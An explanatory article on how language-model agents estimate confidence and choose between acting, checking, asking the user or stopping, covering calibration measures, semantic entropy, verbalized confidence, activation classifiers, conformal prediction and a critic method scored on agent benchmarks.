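# How language-model agents estimate confidence, explore, and weigh risk when choosing actions

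## What does an agent have to decide when it is uncertain?

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. Such agents write and test software, search the web and handle customer requests. They seldom start with all the information they need. A user may leave out a detail that matters, or a file may have an unexpected format. At each step, the agent must decide whether to act on what it knows, find out more, or hand the matter to a person. A good choice depends on how likely success is, how much the agent would learn by investigating further, and how much harm a mistake would do.

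### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model combines instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a text called the prompt. The model reads the prompt and produces either a request to run a tool or a message to the user. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message, which usually answers the request but can also be a question. There may be hundreds of tool calls before then. Researchers use the term "trajectory" for the full sequence of actions and results in one attempt at a task.

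Suppose a user asks a coding agent which customer in a plain-text table has the highest score, and the agent has seen only the file's name. Commas, semicolons or tabs may separate the columns, text may be in single or double quotes, and there may be an extra line above the table. If the agent guesses the format wrong, its code may crash, which the agent will notice, or it may load the table incorrectly and return the wrong customer without an error message. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses this task to study when agents stop gathering information and commit to an answer.

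At any step the agent has roughly four options:

- Act: write code for the likeliest format, say commas, and run it on the whole file.
- Check: print the first few lines, or test one assumption, before relying on it.
- Ask: send the user a question, for instance which of two score columns counts.
- Stop: give the answer as it stands, or decline to give one and hand the task back, which researchers call abstention.

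Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and used its model Claude to classify why the agent had stopped. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results. It stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests in 13% of cases, to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests the agent is somewhat sensitive to its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features may affect the counts.

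### What more information can and cannot settle

Whether it is worth checking or asking depends on the source of the uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, and more information can remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the situation itself and remains however much the agent learns. The terms come from two interpretations of probability, which *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) describes. An aleatoric probability is the stable frequency of an event, and an epistemic probability is a degree of belief. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a widely used introduction to the distinction.

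Uncertainty about the separator in the data file is epistemic, because the separator is fixed and the agent can identify it by looking at the file. If the user also wants a forecast of next week's orders, even an agent that has read every file correctly should give a range, because orders vary from week to week for reasons that no record contains. After a certain point, searching for more data only adds delay.

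There is an exact way to write the split. Let $y$ be the unknown outcome, $x$ the information at hand, and $\theta$ one of the hypotheses that the information leaves open. With $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, and $I$ for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing says about another, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard formula:

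$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta\mid x)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The last term is the epistemic part, which measures how far the hypotheses disagree. If an agent gives even odds to "the file certainly uses commas" and "the file certainly uses semicolons", its total uncertainty is one bit, all of it epistemic. The toss of a coin known to be fair also has one bit of uncertainty, but all of it is aleatoric. The agent's confidence is 0.5 in both cases, but looking before it answers helps only with the file.

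The formula is hard to apply to a deployed language model, which has one fixed set of parameters and so no rival models whose disagreement could be measured. Lin and colleagues point out that treating this single model as the only hypothesis sets the epistemic term to zero and counts missing knowledge as chance. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the distinction between missing knowledge and chance breaks down for agents. Researchers disagree on how to define epistemic uncertainty even in the comma-or-semicolon case. Those who measure it by disagreement between hypotheses call it maximal there, while those who count the remaining hypotheses call it close to minimal, since only two are left. In experiments that Kirchhof and colleagues cite, estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty were also strongly correlated, with rank correlations between 0.8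 and 0.999.

Kirchhof and colleagues object to dividing uncertainty into aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) mainly because the division becomes unclear in conversation. For example, a user might ask when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. The ambiguity is aleatoric if the agent must answer from those words alone, but it becomes reducible if the agent can ask a question. Kirchhof and colleagues still consider the terms useful for conveying the rough intention behind a method, as long as authors define them. When choosing an action, an agent needs the label less than it needs to know which available step, if any, would remove the doubt.

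An agent can look up a missing fact that is in a document or a file, but it has to ask for one that only the user knows. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, built this difference into the prompt. At each step, the model reports its confidence that the chosen action helps and a separate score for how incompletely the user has specified the goal. If the second score passes a threshold, the agent asks the user. Otherwise it proceeds, even if the action is hard and its confidence is low.

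Matsnev tested the method with GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which deliberately left out details. The score, F1, is high only if an agent asks a question in most of the cases that need one and in few of the others. On the household tasks, the method's average F1 across the five models was 73% higher than that of a prompt that asked for one confidence number, and 36% higher than that of a version that also kept past confidence in the agent's memory. F1 does not measure how much the answers improved the agent's work.

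Questions also interrupt the user, who may not know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) tested software tasks with incomplete instructions and a simulated user, and found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. In the same study, a model trained to ask only relevant questions that a user could answer matched the 36.8% score of OpenAI's GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines agents that research a topic and write long answers. It sorts their reactions to an incomplete request into three groups: they ask, they state an assumption and carry on, or they answer as if nothing were missing. Stating an assumption is a middle course between asking and guessing, because the agent doesn't keep the user waiting and the user can see what to correct afterwards.

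Tools and environments add uncertainty that a model cannot discover by examining itself. A web service may fail at random, two search results may contradict each other, or a database may show only part of what it holds. Lin and colleagues recommend verification, repeated queries or an outside source in such cases. The right remedy depends on the problem, since repeating a query can overcome a random failure, but a source with an outdated price will return the same price every time. Lin and colleagues also list errors carried over from earlier steps, which may call for going back and planning again, and false agreement between agents that share a mistake.

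### Measuring confidence

To weigh such options, an agent or the program around it must estimate how likely an action is to succeed. A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 meant to be that probability. The score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate at every value it takes. For example, 80% of the actions scored 0.8 should succeed. In symbols, with $Y=1$ for success and $c$ for the score, $\Pr(Y=1\mid c=p)=p$ for every value $p$ that the score takes.

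Suppose an agent takes ten actions, gives each a confidence of 0.9, and six succeed. The gap between confidence and success is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to scores that vary. It sorts the cases into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{success rate}_b-\text{mean confidence}_b\big|$$

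Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in group $b$, and $N$ is the total number of cases. With a single group, the ten actions have an ECE of 0.3.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $Y_i$, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i-Y_i)^2$, where $Y_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and computing it doesn't require grouping the predictions. If an action succeeds with probability $p$, the expected score for stating $c$ is $p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2$. This is smallest at $c=p$, so a forecaster can't improve its expected score by stating a higher or lower probability than $p$.

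AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every success scored higher than every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The three measures can give very different results for the same ten actions. The table compares four ways of scoring those actions, with ECE calculated using confidence groups one tenth wide.

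| Scores given to ten actions, of which six succeed | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for five (four succeed), 0.4 for five (two succeed) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.97 for the six successes, 0.93 for the four failures | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

An agent that always states its average success rate, 0.6, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for telling good actions from bad. A threshold of 0.5 would allow all ten actions, and a threshold of 0.7 would block all ten. The scores of 0.8 and 0.4 are equally well calibrated but do help distinguish the actions, as the lower Brier score and higher AUROC show. The scores in the last row are far too high, yet they separate successes from failures perfectly. A correction fitted on past cases could change 0.97 to nearly 1 and 0.93 to nearly 0. No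 correction can make a constant score useful for telling actions apart, because every action would still get the same number.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a term for how well the estimates separate likely successes from likely failures, plus a term set by the overall success rate. For the ten actions, the last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Scoring everything 0.9 adds a miscalibration penalty of 0.3² = 0.09, giving a Brier score of 0.33. The mixture of 0.8 and 0.4 subtracts 0.04 for separation, giving 0.20.

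Researchers have paid close attention to calibration since *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks were less well calibrated than older ones, even though they made fewer classification errors. The measures have weaknesses. ECE depends on how the cases are grouped: with a separate group for each score, the last row of the table would have an ECE of 0.39 instead of 0.35. All three measures also require a known outcome for every case, and Lin and colleagues note that a step in the middle of a task often has none, because its worth depends on what happens later.

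### Exploration, exploitation and regret

A confidence estimate describes what the agent knows now, and some actions are useful mainly because they let it learn more. Exploration means choosing an action for the information it may bring, and exploitation means choosing the action that looks best given what the agent already knows. Printing the first lines of the data file to see how the values are separated is exploration. Running the full analysis on the assumption that commas separate them is exploitation, though the agent may still learn something from an error message.

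The bandit problem is the simplest setting in which the two compete. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options whose average rewards it does not know, and sees only the reward of the option it picked. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine (*Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits*, 2013). *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) credits the problem to a 1952 paper by Robbins, while *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) dates its study to the 1930s.

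Regret is the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. If the best option has mean reward $\mu^*$ and the option chosen at time $t$ has mean reward $\mu_{j(t)}$, regret after $T$ choices is $T\mu^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{j(t)}$. For example, if one search tool finds the needed page 70% of the time and another finds it 50% of the time, an agent that uses the weaker tool for 20 of 100 searches has a regret of 20 × 0.2 = 4 pages.

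Pure exploitation, which means always choosing the option with the best record so far, can leave an agent permanently using the worse option. Suppose the agent tries each tool once. The better tool fails 30% of the time and the weaker one succeeds 50% of the time, so there is a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) that the better tool fails and the weaker one succeeds. The agent will then never return to the better tool, because that tool's recorded success rate stays at 0%, while the weaker tool's rate starts at 100% and can never fall to zero. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the difficulty as a competition between collecting informative data and earning reward, and bandit algorithms are rules for managing it.

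### Acting on a state one cannot see

Most agent tasks are more complex than a bandit problem because each action can change the situation as well as reveal information about it. The usual mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has a hidden state, the true condition of the world. In the file example, the hidden state is the file's actual format. Each action may alter the state and returns an observation, such as a printed line or an error message. The agent uses these observations to form a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. It might start with 0.7 for commas, 0.2 for semicolons and 0.1 for tabs. If a test then shows that the file contains no tabs, the belief changes to about 0.78 for commas and 0.22 for semicolons. A reward measures how good the results are after subtracting or discounting penalties along the way, and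 the agent aims to maximize the expected total reward.

Language-model agents fit this description only loosely. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides the state into the record of the interaction, which the agent can read in full, and the contents of outside systems such as a booking database, which it sees only through tools. Classical methods assume a known model of how actions change the world and produce observations, so the agent can update its belief exactly. Lin and colleagues observe that a language-model agent usually has no such model. Any belief it has is implicit in its parameters and in the text it has read, and it may be wrong about the quality of its own reasoning. Much of the research on agent confidence therefore tries to estimate quantities that are given in a POMDP.

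### From a probability to a choice

Expected utility combines these pieces by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a correct answer about the data file has a utility of 1 and a wrong one has 0, and that checking reveals the format for certain but subtracts 0.1. With a confidence of 0.7, acting at once has an expected utility of 0.7, while checking first gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent should check. The two options are equal at a confidence of 0.9, so an agent with a confidence of 0.95 should act without checking.

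Now suppose a wrong answer does damage worth 5, perhaps because it triggers a payment to the wrong customer. At a confidence of 0.95, acting at once is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70, so checking is again the better choice. The agent should now skip the check only if its confidence is above roughly 0.983. It knows as much about the file as before, and only the damage from an error has changed. The same reasoning applies to asking the user questions. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing details, holds that an agent should ask only when the value of the information exceeds the burden of interrupting the user.

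Some agents ask clarifying questions out of fixed habit, regardless of how uncertain they are. Ding and colleagues mention ChatGPT Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long research questions, which always asked one round of clarifying questions before it searched. A single round wastes time when the request is clear and may not be enough when it is vague. In Oh and colleagues' flight-booking example, an agent that is uncertain early in the conversation should ask about dates, budget or stopovers, and should book only once the user's answers and the database have reduced its uncertainty enough.

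Knowing the exact probability of failure is not enough to choose the right action, because an agent may be able to recover from one failure but not from another that is equally likely. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the program saves a copy of each file before Claude edits it, so the user can undo the edit, but it cannot do this for actions on remote databases or live services. Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls that Anthropic studied, Claude classified 0.8% as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These calls could still account for a larger share of the harm, since one of them can do more damage than many file edits.

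These calculations depend on the agent's confidence being accurate. In the example where a mistake has a utility of −5, the agent might state a confidence of 0.99 when actions of this kind succeed only 70% of the time. It would calculate an expected utility of 0.94 for acting at once, which is higher than the 0.9 for checking, so it would act. The true expected utility of acting is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8.

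## How can an agent's confidence in one answer or action be estimated?

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), but it has no built-in measure of whether its answer is correct. Researchers have built confidence scores from these probabilities, from the text the model writes, and from its activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The choice among these sources often depends on which ones a developer can access. A developer who runs an open model can read all three. One who uses a model through an API, an interface for calling it from another program, gets the text, sometimes the token probabilities, and normally not the activations.

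| Method | What it gives | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model was to write this text | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Agreement among samples | How far repeated answers agree | Text | Often five to ten more answers, plus comparisons |
| Verbalized confidence | The probability that the model states | Text | A few tokens or one short call |
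| P(True) | The probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer | Token probabilities | One short call |
| Classifier on activations | A learned estimate of success | Activations and labelled past answers | Almost none after training |
| Conformal prediction | A set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate | Another method's score and labelled past cases | That of the other method |

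### Token probabilities

The probability that a model writes a particular answer $s$ of $N$ tokens, given a context $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$p(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

If the four tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer has probability 0.324. Each further token multiplies in another number below 1, so long answers score low even when the model was nearly sure of every word. Length normalization replaces the product with the geometric mean:

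$$\bar p(s\mid x)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)\Big)$$

This gives 0.75 for the example, and would still give 0.75 if the answer were twice as long with the same pattern of probabilities. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that the correction has little theoretical justification. It assumes that uncertainty doesn't depend on length, but longer answers are sometimes less certain.

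Entropy uses the model's whole distribution at each position instead of only the probability of the generated token. The entropy at position $i$ is $H_i=-\sum_v p(v\mid s_{<i},x)\log p(v\mid s_{<i},x)$, where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The average over positions is high when there were many plausible ways to continue.

These scores take almost no extra compute, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway, but an outside developer can't count on receiving them. In *Critic Experience Bank*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) requested token probabilities from GPT-5.4 while it worked on live websites, and the API returned none for 46% of the calls.

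A more basic problem is that the score measures how likely a wording is, while the agent needs to know how likely the answer is to be right. A model that is certain about the capital of France may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Lettered options avoid this problem by giving each answer only one wording. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The largest were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options and the model answered with a letter, but calibration was much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Confidence can be estimated in a similar way for an agent that picks from a fixed menu of actions, but most agents write their own code and search queries, which can be worded in many ways.

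A token-probability score also depends on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer, its grade and the model's stated confidence fixed, and changed only the prompt under which they read the token probabilities. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Ministral and Qwen families, on four sets of questions. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The token scores' AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so which method looked better on average depended on the prompt. The shift also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Token scores from two agents with different prompts are therefore hard to compare.

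### Agreement among repeated samples

Asking the same question several times shows whether the model keeps giving the same answer. The simplest score is the share of samples that agree with the most common one, which works if answers are short enough to match exactly. Kuhn and colleagues extended the idea to free text with semantic entropy. Their method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over groups instead of over wordings. If $P_c$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

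$$SE=-\sum_c P_c\log P_c,\qquad\text{where}\quad P_c=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x)$$

Two answers belong in the same group if each one implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model trained to recognize implication makes this judgment. Kuhn and colleagues checked its judgments by hand on 300 generated answers and found them correct 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

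Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital five times: "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Australia's capital is Canberra" and "Sydney". If the program treats these as five different answers, the entropy is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, the highest possible for five samples. Grouping them by meaning leaves two groups, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2:

$$-0.8\log_2 0.8-0.2\log_2 0.2\approx 0.72\text{ bits}$$

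This version only counts samples, so it needs only their text. If token probabilities are available, the program can instead add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1. If the four Canberra answers have a combined probability of 0.5 and "Sydney" has 0.1, the shares are 0.83 and 0.17, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. Either figure can be used to rank questions by uncertainty, but neither is yet a probability of being correct.

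In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested semantic entropy on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting mistakes, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on activations.

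The method misses errors that a model makes every time. If all five answers had been "Sydney", the entropy would have been zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore aim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. This restriction matters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy from five samples reached an AUROC of just 0.58 there.

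Grouping can fail too. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some samples gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" and others as "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. Later methods compare answers differently. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which gives each pair of answers a degree of similarity, so a year and a full date can count as related without being equivalent.

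Computation is the main obstacle to using repeated sampling in agents. Drawing ten samples at each of 50 steps takes 500 generations for one task. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces this number by training a classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations during a single generation.

### Asking the model

Verbalized confidence is a number the model gives when prompted for its confidence. This method doesn't require repeated answers or special access to the model. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares three places for an agent to report this number: a field inside the tool call, a tag between the model's reasoning and the call, and a reply to a separate query after each step.

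P(True) is a less direct form of self-report. The program shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "true". Kadavath and colleagues found that their 52-billion-parameter model gave poorly calibrated scores, typically close to 50%, when the prompt contained no examples. Adding twenty worked examples made the scores reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and mathematics than for short answers.

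*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of single-answer methods. It covers 80 models, from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 3, Gemini and Qwen3 families. It used multiple-choice questions to compare token probabilities, confidence stated as a number, and hedging phrases such as "probably", which a separate model converted into a score. The hedging phrases gave the best calibration and the best AUROC overall. Part of that advantage was an artefact of small models often ignoring the instructions. The judging model rated those responses as uncertain, and many of them were also wrong. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. GPT-4.1, for example, was accurate but poorly calibrated.

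Lin and colleagues note that models tend to give high, round numbers when asked how confident they are. These numbers may depend little on the particular answer. Kim and Kang replaced a model's answer with either the correct one or another model's plausible mistake, then asked for a probability. The stated confidence barely distinguished the two. A model's stated confidence can also be badly calibrated when its token probabilities are well calibrated, or the reverse, so *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends specifying which signal each evaluation tested.

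### Classifiers trained on activations

If a developer has records of which past answers were right, they can train a classifier to predict success from the model's activations. The simplest version computes a confidence score $c=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, where $h$ is a list of activations, the weights $w$ and constant $b$ are fitted to the past answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The calculation takes little enough compute to run at every step.

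Kadavath and colleagues trained a more elaborate version to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before the model proposes one. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, recorded the share that were correct, and trained the whole model together with an added output that predicts this share. For the 52-billion-parameter model, AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it was 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on predicting the last word of a story passage. Adding arithmetic, Python and story passages to the training data raised AUROC on the school mathematics problems to 0.752, even though the data still included none of those problems.

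The main weakness of these classifiers is that they depend on familiar tasks. Farquhar and colleagues' simpler classifier also did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Yet a classifier can learn to recognize mistakes that repeated sampling misses. *The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROC values from 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers trained on activations, on the same misconception questions where semantic entropy scored 0.58. There is less evidence for agents. Lin and colleagues surveyed 120 papers and found none that tested whether a classifier trained on factual questions can predict the correctness of actions in long tasks with tools.

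### Correcting scores with past results

Recalibration adjusts scores that are too high or too low, using a function fitted to cases whose outcomes are known. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw score $z_k$ for each option by a single number $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options and $T=2.5$, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.71, and 0.99 becomes 0.86. On three different tests, Kadavath and colleagues found that $T=2.5$ largely corrected the calibration of a model trained with human feedback.

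Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of success. Suppose an agent has taken equally many actions at scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with success rates of 50%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The actions scored 0.7 did worse than those scored 0.6, so the method merges the two groups and assigns both a probability of 0.45. Scores of 0.8 and 0.9 become probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. The method can also turn semantic entropy into a probability if low entropy is treated as a high score. Isotonic regression fits more parameters than temperature scaling, so it needs more past cases to avoid fitting noise.

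Both methods require past cases to resemble the new ones. Lin and colleagues warn that this is doubtful within a trajectory, because situations at late steps may differ from the early ones a developer used to fit the correction.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of a single score. The user chooses an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, and the set contains the right option with probability at least $1-\alpha$, even if the model's probabilities are poor. The method needs a nonconformity score and past cases with known answers. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) defines the score as a measure of how badly a candidate fits the past data. A simple choice is 1 minus the model's probability for the option.

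The calculation has three steps:

1. For each of $n$ past cases, compute the nonconformity score of the option that turned out to be right.
2. Sort these scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ from the bottom as the threshold $\hat q$. With 99 cases and $\alpha=0.1$, this is the 90th.
3. In a new case, keep every option whose nonconformity score is at most $\hat q$.

If $\hat q$ is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. In the earlier data-file example, with probabilities of 0.7 for commas, 0.2 for semicolons and 0.1 for tabs, the set contains commas and semicolons, so the agent should look at the file. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, the set would contain only commas. In KnowNo, a 2023 robot planning system that Lin and colleagues describe, the robot acts if the set contains one action and asks a person for help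 if it contains several.

The guarantee depends on the past and new cases being exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

This guarantee is an average over all cases, and *From Debate to Decision* (2026) stresses that it need not hold for every kind of case. With a 90% guarantee, coverage on hard tasks can still be much lower. The guarantee also doesn't mean that an agent will be right 90% of the time when only one option remains. If the underlying score is uninformative, the sets will be large and the agent will keep asking for help.

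Exchangeability is hard to justify when each step depends on earlier ones. An agent's first steps may resemble the first steps of past tasks, but what it faces at step 20 depends on 19 earlier choices. The conformal rule can itself cause a mismatch with the old data, because an agent that now asks more questions will reach situations missing from that data. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) adjusts the threshold as results come in. This restores the chosen coverage only in the long run, provided the agent's way of choosing actions stabilizes, and guarantees little about any single action.

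### From answers to actions

Researchers developed most of these methods on questions with a reference answer. Actions are harder to compare, because their wording doesn't determine their effect. Lin and colleagues give the example of two different database queries that return the same result, which a text comparison would wrongly count as disagreement. Two identical API calls may also return different results if the database has changed in between. Semantic entropy over actions therefore needs a rule for each kind of task that defines when two actions are equivalent.

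It is also less clear what a confidence score for an action should predict. *Last Step Matters* uses one prompt to elicit the probability that a tool call will retrieve relevant information. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the correctness of a single step is ill-defined when several routes lead to the goal, and uses the probability that the whole task succeeds. Task success is a clear outcome, but its probability may not show whether the next click is a mistake. Oh and colleagues found that, on whole customer-service tasks, token and verbalized scores from GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 were often little better than chance.

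Zeng and colleagues estimate whether the next action will advance the task, and they do so before the agent executes it. A shell command may look sensible and still fail because a file or a permission is missing, and the proposed action alone may give no sign of this. Their method, Critic Experience Bank, supplies evidence from similar actions in earlier tasks. A language model acting as a critic works as follows:

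1. When the agent proposes an action, the program searches a bank of past actions for similar wording in the task, the situation and the action. It retrieves up to two that helped and two that did not.
2. The critic reads these records along with the current task and its history, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. A flag tells the critic if the agent is repeating a recent action.
3. After the task ends, a language model reviews the whole trajectory five times and labels each action as productive or unproductive by majority vote. The program stores the label, the feedback and the critic's original confidence for use in later tasks.

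The bank starts empty, and the critic's parameters never change. Zeng and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Next-80B, using the same model as agent and critic. The tasks were 1,009 recorded web trajectories (Mind2Web), 232 tasks on live websites, 1,000 recorded phone episodes (AMEX) and 200 shell tasks (InterCode-Bash). They used fixed rules to determine which actions counted as productive. On Mind2Web, for example, the agent had to choose the same page element and type of operation as the reference solution.

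The experience bank had the best or tied-best ECE, Brier score and AUROC in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 on the three benchmarks without missing token probabilities. Each cell shows ECE, then AUROC.

| Method, with GPT-5.4 | Mind2Web | AMEX | InterCode-Bash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, length-normalized | 0.707 / 0.340 | 0.233 / 0.683 | 0.563 / 0.595 |
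| Relative probability of five samples (PRO) | 0.205 / 0.589 | 0.694 / 0.400 | 0.438 / 0.452 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.500 / 0.502 | 0.216 / 0.762 | 0.338 / 0.590 |
| P(True) | 0.396 / 0.623 | 0.232 / 0.691 | 0.402 / 0.566 |
| Verbalized confidence after reasoning | 0.459 / 0.596 | 0.199 / 0.765 | 0.339 / 0.524 |
| Critic Experience Bank | 0.176 / 0.704 | 0.183 / 0.776 | 0.254 / 0.635 |

The comparison is not perfectly even, because plain verbalized confidence and PRO scored actions from their own runs, while the other methods all scored the same set. Still, on Mind2Web, GPT-5.4's token probabilities ranked productive actions below unproductive ones more often than not, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at telling them apart.

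Much of the improvement comes from the bank of past experience. Removing it raised the critic's expected calibration error (ECE) on Mind2Web with GPT-5.4 from 0.176 to 0.318. Keeping only the productive examples gave an ECE of 0.241, so the critic benefits from seeing actions that looked reasonable but failed. Replacing the model's retrospective labels with the rule-based ones lowered ECE only slightly, to 0.169.

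The experience bank is better at ranking actions than at estimating the probability that each is productive. The rules counted only 19.4% of GPT-5.4's Mind2Web actions as productive. Assigning a probability of 0.194 to every action would give a Brier score of 0.156, better than the bank's 0.206, though it would not distinguish between actions. The rules may be partly responsible, since they reject any valid route that differs from the reference. Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 grade the actions and accept reasonable alternatives, which raised the productive share to 31.7%. With these grades, the bank's Brier score was 0.159, against 0.217 for a constant forecast, and its AUROC was 0.835.

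Zeng and colleagues also simulated a reviewer who corrects the three actions with the lowest confidence in each Mind2Web task. Without review, 2.1% of the tasks had no wrong step. Review guided by the experience bank raised this to 23.7%, compared with 22.8% for verbalized confidence and 20.7% for token probability. Most of the gain came from correcting three actions perfectly, whichever score chose them. If the reviewer had been given actions known to be wrong, the share would have reached 34.9%. The simulation kept the rest of each recorded trajectory fixed, whereas a real correction would change the pages the agent sees next.

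## Why is confidence in each step not confidence in the whole task?

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most of its long tasks. If every step has a 2% chance of ruining the task, a 50-step task succeeds with probability $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. The agent has an 80% chance of getting through 11 steps and a 50% chance of getting through 34.

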